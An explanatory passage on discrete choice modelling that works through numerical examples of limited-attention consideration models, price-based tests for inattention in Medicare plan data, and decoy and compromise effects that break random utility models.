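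Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give a simple model of it. The buyer has a fixed ranking of products and notices each product i with probability γ_i, independently of the others. The buyer then takes the best product noticed, or nothing if none was. A product is therefore bought if the buyer notices it and nothing better:

P(i) = γ_i × (product of 1 − γ_j over every product j that the buyer ranks above i).

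Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but 20% of buyers notice A, 30% notice B and 90% notice C.

| Product | Calculation | Share | V in a logit model with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 20.0% | 1.27 |
| B | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24.0% | 1.46 |
| C | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 50.4% | 2.20 |
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 5.6% | 0 |

The last column contains the V's an analyst would estimate by assuming that every buyer looked at every product. They fit the shares perfectly but rank the products in the wrong order. If a dollar is worth 0.2 units of V, the analyst would conclude that buyers value C at $4.62 more than A at current prices, although every buyer who notices both takes A. The seller of A might then cut the price when the product needs advertising.

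The error becomes visible when the shop stops selling C. A's share stays at 20%, because C's customers had not noticed A or B, but the logit model predicts that it will rise to 40.3%. If the shop stops selling A instead, B's and C's shares each grow by a quarter, to 30% and 63%. Manzini and Mariotti use this difference to recover the buyer's ranking. If removing one product raises another's sales, the buyer ranks the removed product higher.

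They also recover attention from the share of people who buy nothing. In the example, that share is 56% when only A and B are for sale, 8% with A and C, and 7% with B and C. The probability of missing A is then the square root of 0.56 × 0.08 / 0.07, which is 0.8. The shop must be able to count the visitors who buy nothing, and the method assumes that they left because they noticed none of the products.

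Limited attention can even make pairwise choices cyclic. Suppose buyers again prefer A to B and B to C, but now notice them with probabilities 4/9, 1/2 and 9/10. When the products are offered in pairs, A outsells B by 44% to 28%, B outsells C by 50% to 45%, and C outsells A by 50% to 44%. No set of logit utilities can produce this pattern, although every buyer has the same consistent ranking.

A second label for A also has a different effect here. If buyers notice each label 20% of the time, independently, they notice at least one 36% of the time, so A's total share rises from 20% to 36%. B and C lose customers to an exact copy of A, because a buyer who misses one label may notice the other. The prediction from constant odds that duplicates increase total share is therefore not always a mistake, though the logit explanation for the increase is wrong.

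The model still belongs to the random utility family. Manzini and Mariotti point out that a buyer who misses a product with probability 0.8 makes the same choices as one who is not in the mood for it with probability 0.8, so choices alone again cannot separate taste from error, which here is inattention. They suggest telling the two apart by how a diner reacts when a waiter brings a better dish than the one ordered. A diner who had overlooked the dish on the menu will be pleased, but one who was not in the mood for it will be annoyed.

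Rankings cannot reveal the probability that people consider each item either, even if the analyst knows every utility. Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When the Universe is Too Big*, using a model in which people consider items independently and then form a Plackett-Luce ranking of a fixed length from those they considered. For example, if five items have equal utility and are equally likely to be considered, each comes first a fifth of the time, whether that likelihood is high or low.

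Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues could still calculate limits on how likely people were to consider each item. If people like one item better than another but name it less often, they must consider it less often. The researchers applied this to an experiment in which people named the three US states that had contributed most to the country's history, and separately rated ten states from a list they were given. The ratings showed what people thought of a state once they were reminded of it. With an added assumption about how many states people consider, the researchers calculated that the probability of considering Massachusetts or Virginia was at least 59%, and the probability of considering Missouri was at most 11%.

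### Separating attention from taste

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) show in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that price changes can reveal inattention. This is useful because prices change often, while shops rarely remove products just to test what buyers notice.

Their method relies on a symmetry. In the logit example, adding a dollar to A's price moves 3.0% of all buyers to B, the same share that moves to A when B's price rises by a dollar. Nested and mixed logit models have the same symmetry if a dollar lowers the utility of every product equally. The symmetry breaks if a price rise also prompts buyers to consider other products.

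The simplest case, which Abaluck and Adams (2017) work through in an earlier version of the paper, has two insurance plans. Plan 0 is the buyer's current plan, with price p_0, and plan 1 is a rival with price p_1. The buyer keeps plan 0 without thinking unless something prompts a comparison, which happens with probability μ. This probability depends on p_0. Let f_0 and f_1 be the shares of the two plans among people who compare them. The overall shares are

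s_1 = μ × f_1

s_0 = 1 − μ + μ × f_0.

People who compare the plans care only about the difference in price, so a dollar on p_0 raises f_1 by as much as a dollar on p_1 raises f_0. When we differentiate both shares and subtract, these effects cancel and leave

∂s_1/∂p_0 − ∂s_0/∂p_1 = (∂μ/∂p_0) × f_1.

Dividing both sides by s_1 turns the right-hand side into the proportional change in μ for each dollar on the current plan's price.

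For example, suppose 10% of people switch to the rival. That share rises to 10.8% if the current plan's price goes up by $10, but only to 10.3% if the rival's price falls by $10. The gap of 0.5 percentage points is 5% of the original 10%, so the price rise made people about 5% more likely to compare plans. To estimate the share of people who compare plans, and not just how it changes, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone compares once the current plan is expensive enough, or that the share follows a logistic curve.

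The method cannot detect inattention if people overlook a product equally often at any price, because the symmetry still holds. It can also falsely indicate inattention, for example when buyers mind an extra dollar on one product more than on another.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested it on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random selections of ten goods sold at the university bookstore. The students had $25 to spend and received one of their choices. The experimenters set the probability that each good appeared on the screen, and made expensive goods appear more often. They then estimated the models without using the record of which goods had appeared.

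| | Weight on a dollar of price |
|---|---|
| Logit that assumes students saw all ten goods | −0.054 |
| Consideration model, maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Consideration model, matched to the asymmetries | −0.157 |
| Logit that uses what students really saw | −0.173 |

The ordinary logit's estimate of students' dislike of high prices was less than a third of the true value, because students saw expensive goods more often and so bought them more often. The logit also made one good look unpopular because it seldom appeared. Its estimated constant was −1.41 relative to the tenth good, when the true figure was +0.37. The consideration model's estimates for this good had the right sign but were imprecise (1.47 and 0.61).

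The experimenters generated the selections from the assumed pattern of attention, so the experiment shows that the method works when attention follows that pattern. It didn't test whether real attention follows it. The test was still harder than a computer simulation, because the students' tastes were their own.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then returned to the Medicare drug plans, using data on 79,286 people who already had one. In a given year, 93.7% kept the same plan. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans. An ordinary logit could explain so little switching only by assuming a switching cost equivalent to $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced this to $287. Only about 15% of people looked beyond their current plan, and those who did considered about seven of the 12 available on average.

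Allowing for inattention also changed the sign of the weight on variance, so buyers who appeared to enjoy risk under the ordinary logit now appeared risk averse. The puzzle about out-of-pocket costs remained. Those costs affected which plans people considered, but had a weight close to zero in the choice among those plans.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions about a policy of automatically moving people to the cheapest plan and letting them move back. The model with full attention predicts that everyone returns to their old plan, so nothing changes. The model with inattention predicts that 96% of those moved stay where they are. The average gain over the whole sample is only $46, because many people save less than the cost of adjusting. If the policy moves only people whose savings exceed that cost, it affects 24% of the sample, and they gain $479 each. These figures assume fixed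 premiums, but insurers would probably change them.

The 2017 version includes a test on the travel website Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people considered it, but not how much they liked it. A model fitted to hotels in positions three to ten could predict which hotels would gain most from a place in the top two.

Buyers can also notice a product without noticing all of its attributes. *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models* (Abaluck and Compiani, 2020) shows that if people see an attribute only after searching, ordinary models understate how much people value it. For example, a shopper who never opens the page with the warranty terms cannot respond to a better warranty.

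### Decoys and compromises

In all the models so far in this section, a new product can only take customers from the others. But in 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior product can raise the sales of the product it most resembles.

Suppose a shop sells only A and B, and the logit shares are 52.5% and 47.5%. The shop adds product F, with a quality of 0.5 and a cheapness of 0.6. F is worse than B on both attributes but cheaper than A, so only B beats it on both. F has a V of 2.7, and the logit formula predicts that B's share will fall to 36.9%. In the attraction effect, B's share instead rises above 47.5%. One explanation is that people look for reasons to justify a choice, and being better than F on both attributes is a reason to buy B.

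A rise in B's share when F is added violates regularity, and no random utility model can produce it. In such a model, each buyer has a utility for each product, and these utilities stay the same when F is added. Anyone who buys B from the three products must have a higher utility for B than for A, and so would also have bought B when only A and B were available. Adding F therefore cannot raise B's share. This argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or on whether the random part is taste or error, so it applies equally to logit, nested logit, probit and mixed logit.

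Expected utility with fixed tastes fails for the same reason, because it gives each buyer a single ranking. It can still hold if F changes what buyers believe, for example by suggesting that most shoppers want a cheap product. New options can also change what is worth finding out, as they did for the rationally inattentive printer owner. But a product plainly worse than B gives buyers little reason to investigate anything.

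In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, which is people's tendency to favour a product when it is in the middle of the range. If a shop sells A, B and C, B is the compromise. If the shop replaces C with G, which is better and more expensive than A, A becomes the compromise. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) defines the effect by comparing these two choice sets. The effect occurs when A sells more in the set with G and B sells more in the set with C.

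The logit formula cannot produce this pattern. A can sell more alongside G than alongside C only if G has a smaller exp(V) than C, while B can sell more alongside C than alongside G only if the reverse is true.

The compromise effect does not necessarily violate regularity, because neither choice set contains the other. A random utility model could produce it, but only with peculiar tastes. If each buyer has an ideal mix of quality and price and prefers products closer to it, C takes customers from B and G takes them from A, which is the reverse of the compromise effect. To produce the effect, C must appeal to people whose second choice is A, at the other end of the range. A stronger version, in which adding G makes A sell more than it did with B alone, violates regularity as the attraction effect does.

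### Does this happen with real products?

Many early experiments described products by a few numbers. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the attraction effect typically disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. That same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found few reliable effects when pictures or verbal descriptions distinguished the products.

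Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should appear only if buyers notice that one product beats the decoy and do not already have a strong preference between the two main products. Simonson likewise argued that we learn little about how people respond to an inferior product from a study in which they do not notice it. Trueblood and colleagues found attraction and compromise effects when people judged the areas of rectangles, so these effects do not seem to require numerical information.

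The reply defends the effect as evidence about how people choose, but largely concedes that it matters little in practice. If the effect requires buyers to notice that the decoy is inferior and to have no firm preference, it will be rare among people who know what they like. It seems most plausible for products that shoppers compare in a table of specifications, such as memory cards or phone contracts. An analyst who forecasts coffee sales can probably ignore it. Still, one reliable violation is enough to show that random utility models do not describe every choice.

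### Three additions to Luce's model

Recent models add one mechanism at a time to see how much it explains.

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice*, add salience, a number m for each product that measures how easily it comes to mind. The buyer chooses probabilities to maximise average utility minus a cost of p²/(2m) for each product, where p is the probability of choosing it. Setting the derivative equal to a common multiplier k gives

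p = m × (u − k),

where u is the product's utility and k makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If products A, B and C have utilities of 3.3, 3.2 and 2.7 and saliences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then k is 1.92 and their shares are 27.6%, 25.6% and 46.8%. If the shop stops selling A, k falls, and each remaining product gains share in proportion to its salience. B rises to 32.5% and C to 67.5%, so C gains three times as much as B. In the logit model, the gains would be in proportion to existing shares, and C would gain only 1.8 times as much as B.

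This flexibility requires one extra parameter per product. Chambers and colleagues fitted several models to 14.85 million simulated datasets and found that their weighted linear model generally predicted better than the logit and the nested logit. The probit did better in some cases, though it has more parameters. The simulated buyers all had consistent rankings, so the results do not show how well the model predicts real shoppers. The weighted linear model is also a random utility model, so it cannot explain the attraction effect.

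Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, model a buyer who first shortlists every product whose value is within some distance of the best one, then chooses from the shortlist with logit probabilities. The distance may depend on which products are available. This is close to satisficing, except that the buyer keeps all the good-enough products instead of taking the first.

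The shortlist can break regularity even when the distance is fixed. Suppose the distance is 0.55, and the shop sells B and three products that each have the same V as C. B's V is 0.5 higher than theirs, so all four make the shortlist, and B gets 35.5% of sales. The shop then adds A, whose V is 0.1 higher than B's. The three weaker products are now 0.6 below the best product, so they drop off the shortlist. B competes only with A, and its share rises to 47.5%.

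Buyers are better off in this example, so Caliari and Petri do not count it as choice overload. They reserve the term for violations of regularity that make the buyer worse off. They prove that in their model these occur only if a product can make the shortlist in a large choice set but not in a smaller one. For instance, a buyer offered A and C might easily see that C is worse and always take A. If adding B makes the comparison harder and the buyer becomes less selective, C makes the shortlist and gets 22.4% of sales, and the buyer's average V falls from 3.30 to 3.13.

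The shortlist still cannot fully explain the attraction effect. A decoy could raise B's share by making the buyer selective enough to drop A from the shortlist, but only if the buyer ranks B above A. A different decoy could raise A's share in the same way only if the buyer ranks A above B. One buyer with a fixed ranking therefore cannot respond to both decoys, although a population with mixed rankings could.

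Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, apply limited attention to attributes. In their additive rule, a product earns points for its rank on each attribute. With three products, the best gets 3 points and the worst gets 1. To find the probability that the buyer chooses a product, the rule multiplies its points on each attribute by the attention that attribute receives, averages the results over attributes, and divides by the total points available. Any remaining probability goes to buying nothing.

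Suppose quality has an attention weight of 0.9 and cheapness 0.6. With only A and B on offer, A gets (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6) / 6 = 40%, and B gets (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6) / 6 = 35%. Now suppose the menu also includes a decoy that ranks below B on both attributes but above A on cheapness.

| | A | B | Decoy | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the decoy | 40% | 35% | – | 25% |
| With the decoy | 27.5% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |

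B overtakes A, and Basu Mallik and colleagues call this reversal the attraction effect. The example violates constant odds, but it doesn't violate regularity, because B's share has fallen. A random utility model could reproduce these two rows if the decoy appealed mostly to buyers of A.

The rule can violate regularity in larger choice sets. Among three products, one that ranks last on both attributes gets 12.5% of sales, and adding an even worse fourth product raises that share to 15%. The product that gains here is one that almost nobody should want, whereas in the experiments it is usually a serious contender.

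The additive rule also cannot make a compromise the most popular product. Suppose A ranks first on quality and last on cheapness, C ranks the opposite way, and B ranks second on both. B beats A only if cheapness gets more attention than quality, and beats C only if it gets less. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that giving second place nearly as many points as first could avoid this.

### What an error term can absorb

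A logit model with a constant for each product can reproduce any set of market shares if the shop's products never change and every product sells. A good fit to one choice set is therefore no evidence against any of these shortcuts.

Satisficing with a fixed threshold, elimination by aspects, consideration with fixed probabilities and the weighted linear model all belong to the random utility family. Correlated errors or a mixed logit can therefore approximate their predictions when the choice set changes, though independent Gumbel errors are not enough. The estimated tastes will then reflect more than taste. If people overlook a product, the model will treat it as one they dislike and underestimate what they would gain from seeing it.

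Attention is harder to capture in a logit when it depends on price. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that a consideration model with logit tastes is equivalent to a logit in which each product's V depends directly on its rivals' attributes. Constants for each product or shelf cannot capture that dependence. In the bookstore experiment, a full-attention logit with a separate price weight for each good also failed to reproduce the students' responses.

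If utilities stay the same when a product is added, no distribution of errors can account for a violation of regularity. The analyst has to let V depend on the choice set, for instance by giving a bonus to any product that beats a neighbour on every attribute. For F to raise B's share above the original 47.5%, this bonus must exceed 0.44, equivalent to a price cut of about $2.20. The logit formula still turns the new V's into probabilities, but V no longer measures only what the product is worth to the buyer, because B's V changes when F is added even though B is the same product.
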